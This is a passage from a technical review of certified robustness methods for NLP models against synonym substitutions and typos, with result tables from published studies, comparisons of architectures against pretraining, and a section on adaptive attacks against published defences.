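"Good film" scores 4. Across the options for the first word, the first number lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. For the second word, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second is always 1. The lowest possible score combines the low end of each number that raises the score with the high end of each number that lowers it. That gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 for the first word and 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 for the second. The score is at least 1, so no allowed replacement can change the answer.

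The same method gives a highest score of 7, although no real version scores above 6. The ranges also allow the vector (3, 0), which belongs to no word. In a deeper network, each layer's ranges become the next layer's inputs. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, not the number of versions.

This slack grows quickly when the network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as attention does with queries and keys. Let t be 0 for the original word and 1 for its synonym, and suppose one coordinate of a query is q = 1 + t and the matching coordinate of a key is k = 2 − t. Their product is 2 for both words. But q and k each lie between 1 and 2, so interval multiplication, which ignores that k falls as q rises, gives a range of 1 to 4. An attention score adds up many such products. The softmax then divides one uncertain quantity by another, the resulting weights multiply uncertain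 values, and the next layer starts from the widened ranges.

### Training a network to fit its bounds

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bounds to train and certify classifiers. Their attacker could change every word of a text at once. Each word could be replaced by one of up to eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, as long as the replacement was within a distance limit and did not make the text much less probable under a language model. The median IMDB review had 10³¹ versions under these rules. On SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

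Training minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the intervals allow. The intervals started at zero width and grew during training. The table shows accuracy under a genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy, which is the share of texts for which the bounds prove the answer correct in every allowed version. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

| Attacked / certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Training on randomly altered texts | Training on the bounds |
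|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, Decomposable Attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the convolutional network trained on its bounds, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the one trained on altered texts. A low certified accuracy therefore does not show that the answers are fragile, because the bounds may be loose.

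The guarantee lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The certified convolutional network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

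Jia and colleagues passed each word's vector through a learned layer before calculating its range, so that training could rearrange the vectors until a word and its neighbours fitted tightly into a box. Without this layer, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB, barely better than guessing. The LSTM did worst of the three IMDB networks, perhaps because the calculated ranges get looser with every word it reads.

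They also considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, much as synonym encoding does. But chains of neighbours would have joined 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one cluster, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Interval bounds avoid this problem because each word's range includes only its own neighbours.

### Tighter bounds for transformers

Intervals are too loose for a stack of attention layers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced the first method for certifying transformers, which keeps each limit as a formula in the perturbed word vectors instead of a fixed number. If q lies between l and u, and k between l′ and u′, then

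l′q + lk − ll′ ≤ qk ≤ u′q + lk − lu′.

The lower limit follows from (q − l)(k − l′) ≥ 0, and the upper limit from (q − l)(u′ − k) ≥ 0. In the earlier example, the lower limit is q + k − 1 = 2 and the upper limit is 2q + k − 2 = 2 + t. The range shrinks from 1–4 to 2–3 because the rise in q and the fall in k partly or wholly cancel.

Shi and colleagues trained transformers of one to three layers without pretraining. They calculated how far one word's vector could move in any direction with the model's answer guaranteed to stay the same. They also searched the vocabulary for the nearest real word that changed the answer. The table gives average distances for ten Yelp sentences.

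| Distance for one word (Yelp) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word that changes the answer | 1.005 | 1.103 | 1.090 |
| Certified with linear formulas | 0.483 | 0.149 | 0.072 |
| Certified with intervals | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With three layers, the guarantee covers only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. It covers a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the certified region. Shi and colleagues also certified changes to two words at once in sentences of up to 16 words, though the certified regions were smaller. They left out BERT because they could not calculate tight limits for it. To tighten the limits for their own models, they changed layer normalization so that it no longer divides by the spread of the coordinates. That division is the step that lets a transformer amplify tiny differences.

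*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) certified robustness to replacing words with listed synonyms, instead of to any change within a region around a vector. When the bound on the model's score is linear, each word contributes a separate term, so a short calculation finds the worst combination of, say, six replacements without trying them all. For the ordinary models in the table, the certified figures are the best from three methods of calculating bounds.

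| SST-2 accuracy (%) | Clean | Certified, one replacement | Certified, up to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary training | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 82.0 | 65.0 | 38.7 |
| LSTM, trained on its bounds | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, trained on its bounds | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

The large difference between the two ordinary models is in how much the method can prove, so it does not show that the LSTM is more fragile. In the *Double Perturbation* experiments on the same dataset, synonym attacks succeeded more often against a small transformer than against an LSTM. After training on the bounds, the transformer leads by 0.8 points, less than the LSTM's variation between runs.

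Later methods track dependencies more closely. A zonotope represents each number as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms. With an error term e between −1 and 1, q becomes 1.5 + 0.5e and k becomes 1.5 − 0.5e. Their sum is exactly 3, whereas intervals would give 2 to 4. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) attributes the greater precision of zonotopes to these shared terms. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. Their method, DeepT, certified regions with radii averaging 28 times those of the previous best method. It was also the first to certify transformers when an attacker may replace every word in a long sequence with any of its synonyms. Checking every version of a sequence would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long, so the certified sequences probably had far fewer versions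 than the 10¹⁹ in the opening example.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightened the bounds on another step, the softmax, which helped on images and on a transformer trained on SST-2. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, returned to the product qk. Shi and colleagues' upper limit in the example was 2 + t, but q + 2k − 2 = 3 − t is equally valid. The average of the two is 2.5 for every t, so the range becomes 2–2.5. Liu and colleagues search for the best mixture of the two limits for every product in the network, with the same kind of optimization used to train models.

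Liu and colleagues tested ten models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a four-layer compact version of BERT. By comparison, even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers. In the best cases, their certified distance was 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method with six layers and about 2.7 times with TinyBERT. With one layer there was little or no gain. Liu and colleagues perturbed only one word at a time and did not use DeepT as a baseline. They describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

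### Attention with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network, so that no separate calculation is necessary for each text. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it:

K = max ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖.

Suppose f is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest score. If the margin on some text is m, no change to the input smaller than m/K can change the predicted label.

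Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proved. Suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, c and −c, and each number serves as its own query, key and value. A slight change to the first token changes that token's output by (1 + 2c²)/3 times as much. This ratio is 1 when c is 1, 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100. It has no upper limit because the attention formula doesn't limit c.

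In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the sizes of the vectors and weights. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. They divided attention scores by d, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of √d, which keeps a score small even when the query and key point in the same direction. They also removed layer normalization.

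Newhouse and colleagues also had to change the connections between layers. An ordinary transformer computes x + block(x) at each step, which can double a perturbation even if the block never enlarges one. Over 12 steps, the perturbation could grow 4,096-fold. They instead used a weighted average of x and block(x), which doesn't enlarge a perturbation if the block doesn't.

These changes worked well in a small transformer with 2 million parameters, which reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. For models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text, the guarantee required much greater tradeoffs.

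| Model, 145 million parameters | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Tightest limit | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

If an answer leads by 2, and a bound of 10 means that the lead can change by at most 10 times the change in the input, then no input change smaller than 0.2 can reverse it. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ would protect against nothing that could occur in practice. Newhouse and colleagues' bound gives less protection than this calculation suggests, because it limits the root-mean-square change over all the model's outputs, and a single score could change by more. But multiplying worst cases layer by layer probably overstates the sensitivity of the model with the loosest bound. Its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared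 with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on small image classifiers without attention. Two classifiers had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, but the one with a bound of 15.2 stayed more accurate under stronger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. This supports the general idea but isn't evidence about synonyms. Other designs of this kind come largely from research on images. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites LipsFormer and LipshiFT, both vision transformers. When Newhouse and colleagues trained LipsFormer on the same internet text, it reached 30.1% with a bound of 10¹³⁰.

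### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many copies of a text, each with words replaced at random, and returns the most common answer. It needs no limits on the network's internal values. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies the method to synonym attacks and proves how far an attacker can shift the share of copies that produce each answer.

The proof depends on overlap. Each word has a list of random replacements. If "good" and "decent" have nearly the same list, the random versions of "a good film" and "a decent film" are nearly the same too, so the model's votes on them must be similar. Let oᵢ be the share of word i's list that it has in common with the synonym whose list overlaps least. An attacker who replaces every word can change the probability of any answer by at most

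s = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ.

The answer is certified if the winner's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2s, because an attacker may be able to lower the first by up to s and raise the second by up to s. With three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, s is 0.143. A vote of 85% to 15% is then certified, since its lead of 0.70 exceeds 0.285. With 20 such words, 2s is above 1, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

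Long reviews can still be certified because many of the lists overlap completely. Ye and colleagues grouped words connected by chains of synonyms. In groups of up to 100 words, every word has the same list. In larger groups, each word's list contains only its 100 nearest neighbours, so the lists overlap only partly. Longer lists increase the overlap but damage the text more. With a convolutional network on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of up to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of up to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

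Because smoothing needs only the model's outputs, it also worked with BERT, reaching a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Jia and colleagues' interval method reached 79.74% with a convolutional network and the same synonym lists. On Amazon reviews, smoothing certified 24.92% of texts and the interval method 14.00%, so most texts had no guarantee under either method.

Smoothing needs many runs of the model for each text, and because the votes are a sample, each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%. Ye and colleagues also contrast the smoothed BERT's certified accuracy of 87.35% with an ordinary BERT's 20.1% accuracy under attack by TextFooler. But the certified figure is a valid minimum only against an attacker who stays within Ye and colleagues' lists, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, a stricter limit than TextFooler's.

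Most recent work on certifying large language models builds on this approach. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favours it because it does not depend on the model's structure, while some other certification methods are difficult to scale. It also describes a 2023 method that deletes tokens at random to certify large models against inserted text or an added suffix. Some of the shortened prompts contain none of the attacker's tokens, so they are also shortened versions of the original prompt. The certificate depends on how accurately a detector classifies the original prompt. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote over the resulting labels. Voting suits tasks with a fixed set of labels but does not directly certify free-form answers, because two samples may never match.

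### What a certificate covers

A synonym certificate covers only the listed replacements, in the positions and numbers its calculation allowed. It gives no guarantee for a paraphrase, a reordering or an added sentence. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that the transformer methods of Shi and colleagues and of Bonaert and colleagues do not cover insertions, deletions or swaps. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, let users define and combine such changes, for example synonyms together with duplicated words. Their method gives a broader guarantee than those transformer methods, but it requires a recurrent network, an older architecture that reads the text step by step.

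A certificate also doesn't show that the model understood the text, since a classifier that gives every text the same label is provably robust too.

The synonym list itself may be wrong. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, in which "overpriced" is a close neighbour of "expensive". If a list includes that pair, a model certified on "an expensive meal" is guaranteed to give "an overpriced meal" the same label, even when the difference in meaning should change the label.

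## Architecture compared with pretraining, scale and training data

Pretrained transformers usually differ from older recurrent networks in size, pretraining and tokenizer as well as architecture, so a gap in robustness between them can have several causes. The best-known early comparisons leave out the two most informative cases, a transformer without pretraining and an LSTM whose entire network was pretrained. Hsieh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both attacked small transformers without pretraining, but got conflicting results.

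### Tests on text from a new source

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 models on texts from a different source than their training data. A model that has learned shortcuts specific to its training set should do badly on such texts, even though they contain no perturbations. In one experiment, models trained on IMDB's long reviews by ordinary viewers classified SST-2's short sentences by professional critics, or the other way round. The older networks used published word vectors, either word2vec or GloVe.

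| Accuracy lost on the new source (points) | Trained on IMDB, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word2vec vectors | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 26.3 | 9.5 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| BERT-base | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| BERT-large | 4.3 | 5.3 |
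| RoBERTa-large | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Among the models trained on IMDB, replacing word2vec with GloVe reduced the LSTM's loss by 14.9 points. Replacing the LSTM with a convolutional network reduced the loss by 18.3 points with word2vec but by only 0.5 points with GloVe. The effect of the architecture therefore depended heavily on the word vectors. Among the models trained on SST-2, the convolutional network with GloVe had a smaller loss than either version of BERT.

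Pretrained transformers had a much larger advantage in rating how similar two sentences are. Averaged over four changes in the source of the sentences, the correlation with human ratings (where 100 is perfect) fell by 37 points for an LSTM with GloVe vectors and by 8 points for BERT-base. Part of this gap may be due to a difference in design, because the LSTM turned each sentence into a separate vector and compared the two by their cosine, while BERT read both sentences together.

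On ReCoRD, which asks questions about news articles, the apparent advantage disappears once test difficulty is taken into account. Four of the five models did worse on Daily Mail articles after training on CNN articles, but better on CNN articles after training on Daily Mail articles, so the CNN test was probably easier. Averaging the two directions cancels this difference and leaves a loss of about 1.5 points each for an older question-answering network with GloVe vectors, DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, and no loss for RoBERTa.

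Larger models were not more robust in these tests. On sentence similarity, BERT-large lost 11 points on average, 3 more than BERT-base. RoBERTa-large has nearly the same size and design as BERT-large but lost only 6 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger pretraining set. They point out that the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. But GloVe's training produces only one vector per word, while BERT's also trains the network to combine words.

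By contrast, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust to noisy data than bag-of-words models, LSTMs and convolutional networks.

### Misspellings and added phrases

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) applies the 2018 stress tests by Naik and colleagues to the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders. It compares the results with those of two LSTM models from the 2018 tests.

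| Accuracy (%) | Original | One misspelled word | "And true is true" added to second sentence | Same phrase added five times to first sentence | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 85.3 | 64.3 | 87.5 | 63.9 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 79.5 | 61.2 | 83.7 | 64.6 |
| Stacked LSTMs | 74.2 | 51.1 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 15.1 |
| Plain LSTM | 70.2 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 49.7 | 13.2 |

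Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the transformers are more robust. They were more accurate than the plain LSTM on every test, but they were also more accurate on the original sentences. When a word was misspelled, the plain LSTM lost 7.4% of its accuracy and BERT lost 7.6%. When the phrase was added to the second sentence, the plain LSTM lost 19% and the transformers lost between 20% and 29%.

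When the phrase appeared five times in the first sentence, the transformers lost less than 3% of their accuracy, while the plain LSTM lost 29%. This difference may come from the architecture itself, because the plain LSTM averages its states over the whole sentence and twenty extra words dilute that average, whereas attention can give those words little weight. But the transformers did not simply ignore the phrase, since one copy in the second sentence lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, and further copies brought it almost back to its original level.

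The transformers led by about 50 points or more on antonyms, which should usually change the answer to "contradiction". Aspillaga and colleagues attribute the lead to pretraining on a large, varied body of text, but they did not test a transformer without this pretraining.

They also tested question answering on SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a paragraph. When they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of the paragraph, an LSTM model lost 70.7% of its correct answers, BERT lost 59.0% and RoBERTa lost 46.3%. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa, which have almost the same architecture, is slightly larger than the gap between the LSTM and BERT. RoBERTa's extra pretraining may explain this, although it also has a different tokenizer, which matters for typos. When the researchers added a misleading sentence to the paragraph, the LSTM lost 50.7%, BERT 21.7% and RoBERTa 18.1%,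 so the gap between the LSTM and BERT was much larger than the gap between BERT and RoBERTa.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers also differ in architecture. BERT is an encoder, which processes each token using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 is a decoder, which uses only the words before the token, and T5 combines an encoder with a decoder. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared the three under eight perturbations, including dropped nouns, dropped verbs and changed characters. It defined robustness as the score on perturbed text divided by the score on clean text, and ranked GPT-2 first, T5 second and BERT third.

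GPT-2's lead is partly a product of measuring robustness by the share of clean accuracy a model keeps. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, GPT-2 kept 97% of its accuracy after random character changes, T5 kept 65% and BERT 43%. But GPT-2's clean accuracy was only 72.1%, against 83.1% for BERT, so their accuracies after the changes were about 70% and 36%. Roughly two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so GPT-2's score is close to what a model would get by always answering "paraphrase", and BERT's is close to the score for always answering "not a paraphrase". The character changes may have left both models unable to compare the sentences, with each giving a different default answer.

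On SST-2, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 had clean accuracies within about two points of one another, and changing characters in the input lowered all three to about 79%. The duplicate-question task QQP gives better evidence of a difference. The models started within about one point of one another, and the same perturbation lowered GPT-2 and T5 to 83% and BERT to 78%. The models' tokenizers and pretraining data also differ, so BERT's encoder design may not be the cause.

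Some of the perturbations should also change the correct answer. In CoLA, models classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and dropping the verb usually makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. GPT-2 kept 24% of its score on this test and BERT kept 5%, but a model that correctly changed its answer when the verb was missing would look fragile by this measure.

### Larger and newer models

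The models in these three comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and none was trained to follow instructions. Results for later models suggest that size helps with some changes of wording but not others. In tests by Shaib and colleagues, the largest OLMo-2 model handled paraphrased prompts much better than the smallest, but did no better when a question used a sentence pattern from another subject.

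When Labiosa and colleagues tested models on input with typing errors, Llama 3 8B kept more of its correct answers than the smaller Phi-3.5. The two models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

### Examples that teach syntax

A model's inductive bias can come from earlier training as well as from its architecture. The simplest way to supply one is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples with correct labels and leaves the network unchanged. McCoy and colleagues removed most of BERT's failures on HANS by adding training examples like those in the test. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) also reports that training on examples with altered syntax makes a model less dependent on shortcuts.

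Augmentation has to be repeated for each new task. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, tried to teach T5-base a more general skill. They parsed 2.1 million sentences and generated two random transformations for each. A transformation assigns one of 14 operations to each grammatical relation. For "Mary saw a cat", reversing the order at the object gives "a cat Mary saw", and bracketing the object gives "Mary saw (obj a cat)". The model received the sentence and the list of operations but not the parse tree, so it had to identify which words were the object.

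The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples of each new task. For comparison, they gave another T5 extra training in writing out parse trees.

| Outputs exactly right (%) | T5 | T5 trained to parse | T5 trained on transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 40.2 | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 34.4 | 39.9 | 53.8 |
| Emphasizing an adjective | 7.3 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
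| Emphasizing a verb | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Most of the gain on the first two tasks came from practice in using syntax, and just over a quarter came from training to parse. Lindemann and colleagues also found attention heads that look up which operation applies to a word. When they fine-tuned the model on new artificial transformations and then blocked the relevant heads, accuracy fell by an average of 30 points, while blocking other look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. Training had evidently built a mechanism that the model reused on new tasks.

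The new bias had mixed results on SLOG, a test of turning unfamiliar sentence structures into logical formulas. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 79.8% for phrases nested more deeply than in training, but fell from 81.4% to 47.6% for questions about a part of the sentence that no training question had covered, such as the indirect object. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, about as much as it varies between runs.

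### Training on artificial sequences first

In pre-pretraining, researchers briefly train a model on artificial sequences before it processes any natural text. They often use *k*-Shuffle Dyck, which interleaves several kinds of brackets, as in "( [ ( ] ) )". Every opening bracket has a matching closing one, possibly far away. Earlier researchers argued that this training biases a model toward nested structure, which then helps it learn grammar.

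In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on brackets for 500 steps and then on one of four mixtures of ordinary text. For the control group, they replaced the bracket training with 500 steps of additional ordinary text.

The general benefit remained at three and seven billion parameters. At three billion, pre-pretraining on brackets raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the control text. On one data mixture, the pre-pretrained model of this size scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At seven billion parameters, the average gain was smaller, at 0.6 points, but it was positive at every stage measured.

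Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if it was larger than its variation over the second half of training. Across 12 combinations of model size and text, the benchmark gain was stable in ten, but the gain on the grammar test BLiMP was stable in only one. They also tried other artificial tasks at three billion parameters. One adds markers that show which brackets match. Another predicts a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule, and a third removes repeated tokens from a list. The last two have no nested structure.

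| Artificial task | Change in benchmark average | Change in BLiMP | Change in retrieval loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automaton | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing repeats | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Training on the cellular automaton helped about as much as training on brackets, so nested structure is apparently not necessary. Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the useful tasks teach a model to find a particular earlier position in a long text. The retrieval loss measures this ability by having the model repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text. This explanation fits the four tasks, but not every run. After 100 billion tokens of web text, the three-billion-parameter model with bracket training scored 1.6 points higher than the ordinary model on the benchmarks, although its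 retrieval loss was slightly worse.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers on sequences generated by 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. They then pretrained the transformers on web text, with some of the training sequences replaced by random tokens. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model needed 49% fewer tokens of text to reach the final loss of a model that had skipped the first step. In experiments with a smaller model, starting with sequences of brackets helped less, and starting with random tokens hardly helped at all. Sequences that matched the networks' output only in the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples gave almost no benefit, so the model must have learned something from longer-range patterns.

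This is robustness to errors in the training data. Guo and colleagues measured loss on clean text, and Yamaguchi and colleagues used unaltered benchmarks, so neither experiment shows that artificial sequences protect a model's answers against typos or rewording.

### Varying design and data in one study

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, varied both architecture and pretraining text and tested all the models on the question-formation task of McCoy, Frank and Linzen, in which the training examples fit both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure. The models followed the design of T5. Some were pretrained on five million words of speech addressed to children, others on ten million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the correct auxiliary verb. Each layer count applies to both the encoder and the decoder.

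| Layers | Speech to children, 5 million words | Wikipedia, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, going from two layers to eight added 38 points with Wikipedia text and 24 with speech addressed to children. Switching from Wikipedia to child-directed speech added 41 points at two layers and 27 at eight, with half as many words. The two effects are similar in size, and layers beyond the eighth added almost nothing. Each model was pretrained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

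They conclude that depth matters more than width, based mainly on larger models pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. In those models, adding parameters as extra layers raised accuracy about three times as fast as adding them by widening the feed-forward layers. Results from the small Wikipedia models are less clear. With eight layers, doubling the width of the vectors, along with other dimensions, raised accuracy from 7% to 46%, as much as increasing the number of layers from two to eight did.

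The kind of text mattered even when the number of words was the same. An eight-layer model trained on 100 million words scored 67% with web text and 27% with Wikipedia. When child-directed speech was added to these larger collections, the scores were lower, at 60% and 20%. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a model might benefit more from learning this simpler language first.

Lindemann and colleagues compared their extra training with networks designed to convert sentences into logical formulas. When test questions about flights needed longer formulas than any in training, ordinary T5 got 32.0% right, T5 with the extra training 38.4% and the specialized network 41.4%, though the specialized network's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. On questions like those in training, ordinary T5 scored 85.5%, T5 with the extra training 84.2% and the specialized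 network 76.6%. Compared with ordinary T5, the specialized network therefore gained slightly more than the extra training did on the hard questions, but it lost nearly nine points on the familiar ones, while the extra training lost about one. On SLOG, another specialized parser scored 99.9% on deeper nesting but only 20.7% on the unfamiliar questions, far below ordinary T5.

For synonyms and typos, more training data often helped about as much as a new design. Training on altered texts usually helped Sourati and colleagues' classifiers more than prototypes did. Pagnoni and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 model with far more training data nearly matched the byte-based BLT on noisy text.

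## What architecture cannot defend against

Better designs and more training data can make a model's answers more stable, but neither removes every source of failure. Attackers can study a design and search for its weak points. A model that ignores small changes may miss the ones that reverse the meaning, and a model that handles synonyms well may still misread a negation. Sometimes the correct answer depends on information the text doesn't contain.

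### Attackers who know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that attackers build after the defence is complete, using what they know about it. Their only restriction is the threat model, which specifies what they can see and which changes they can make. If the designers then alter the defence, the new version requires a new attack.

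The same work recommends running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if all of them fail on it. Suppose a model answers 100 texts correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30. Robust accuracy on these texts appears to be 70% under either attack alone, but is at most 40% when both are counted.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still reduced every defence's accuracy to well below the claimed figure, using only known techniques. They advise attackers to keep the attack simple and aim it at the whole defence, including any processing of the input before it reaches the network. They also recommend identifying the components the defence depends on,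 trying several search methods, and maximizing a quantity that tracks the attack's success. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, so they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated.

One of the thirteen defences was a change of architecture. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive, so the network's scores jump. Attackers normally use the gradient to find the small change that raises the error most, but these jumps make the gradient useless. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on small photographs when they combined the method with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the design had made the model's errors harder to find without removing them. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the input at each step, which smoothed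 out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The designers had also tested examples made by attacking a separately trained copy of the network. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Static text collections such as AdvGLUE have the same weakness. They can reveal real problems, but a model that passes them may still be vulnerable to a new search. Testing a defence only on static examples therefore doesn't measure how well it resists an attacker who can adapt, as the search aimed at Mamba-2's memory showed.

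Defences that use randomness also need repeated tests on the same input. Another of the thirteen defences draws random values each time it classifies an image. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered image several times, the model misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. The same attack could work against random attention weights or random mixtures of synonyms if the model draws new values for every query.

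These results are mainly a warning about testing methods, since all thirteen defences concern numerical changes of limited size, not changes of wording. Static tests remain useful for everyday noise, because people don't choose their typos to do the most damage. A certificate holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within its stated set of changes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that only a strong adaptive test can show that the idea behind a defence helps, though they do not call the ideas behind these thirteen worthless.

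### When small changes reverse the meaning

Suppose a model must decide whether the victim in "the dog bit the man" is a person or an animal. Swapping the nouns to get "the man bit the dog" changes two of the five words and makes the victim an animal. "The hound nipped the fellow" changes three words, but the victim is still a person. A model that correctly answers "person" for the original sentence, and keeps its answer under any change of up to two words, will get the swapped sentence wrong. Guaranteeing the same answer only for one-word changes would leave the paraphrase unprotected and would still force the wrong answer on "the dog bit the cat".

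Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this problem for any measure of distance between inputs. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input x and O(x) the correct label. If the model labels x correctly, it can fail on a nearby input x′ in two ways:

too sensitive: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x)

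too invariant: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

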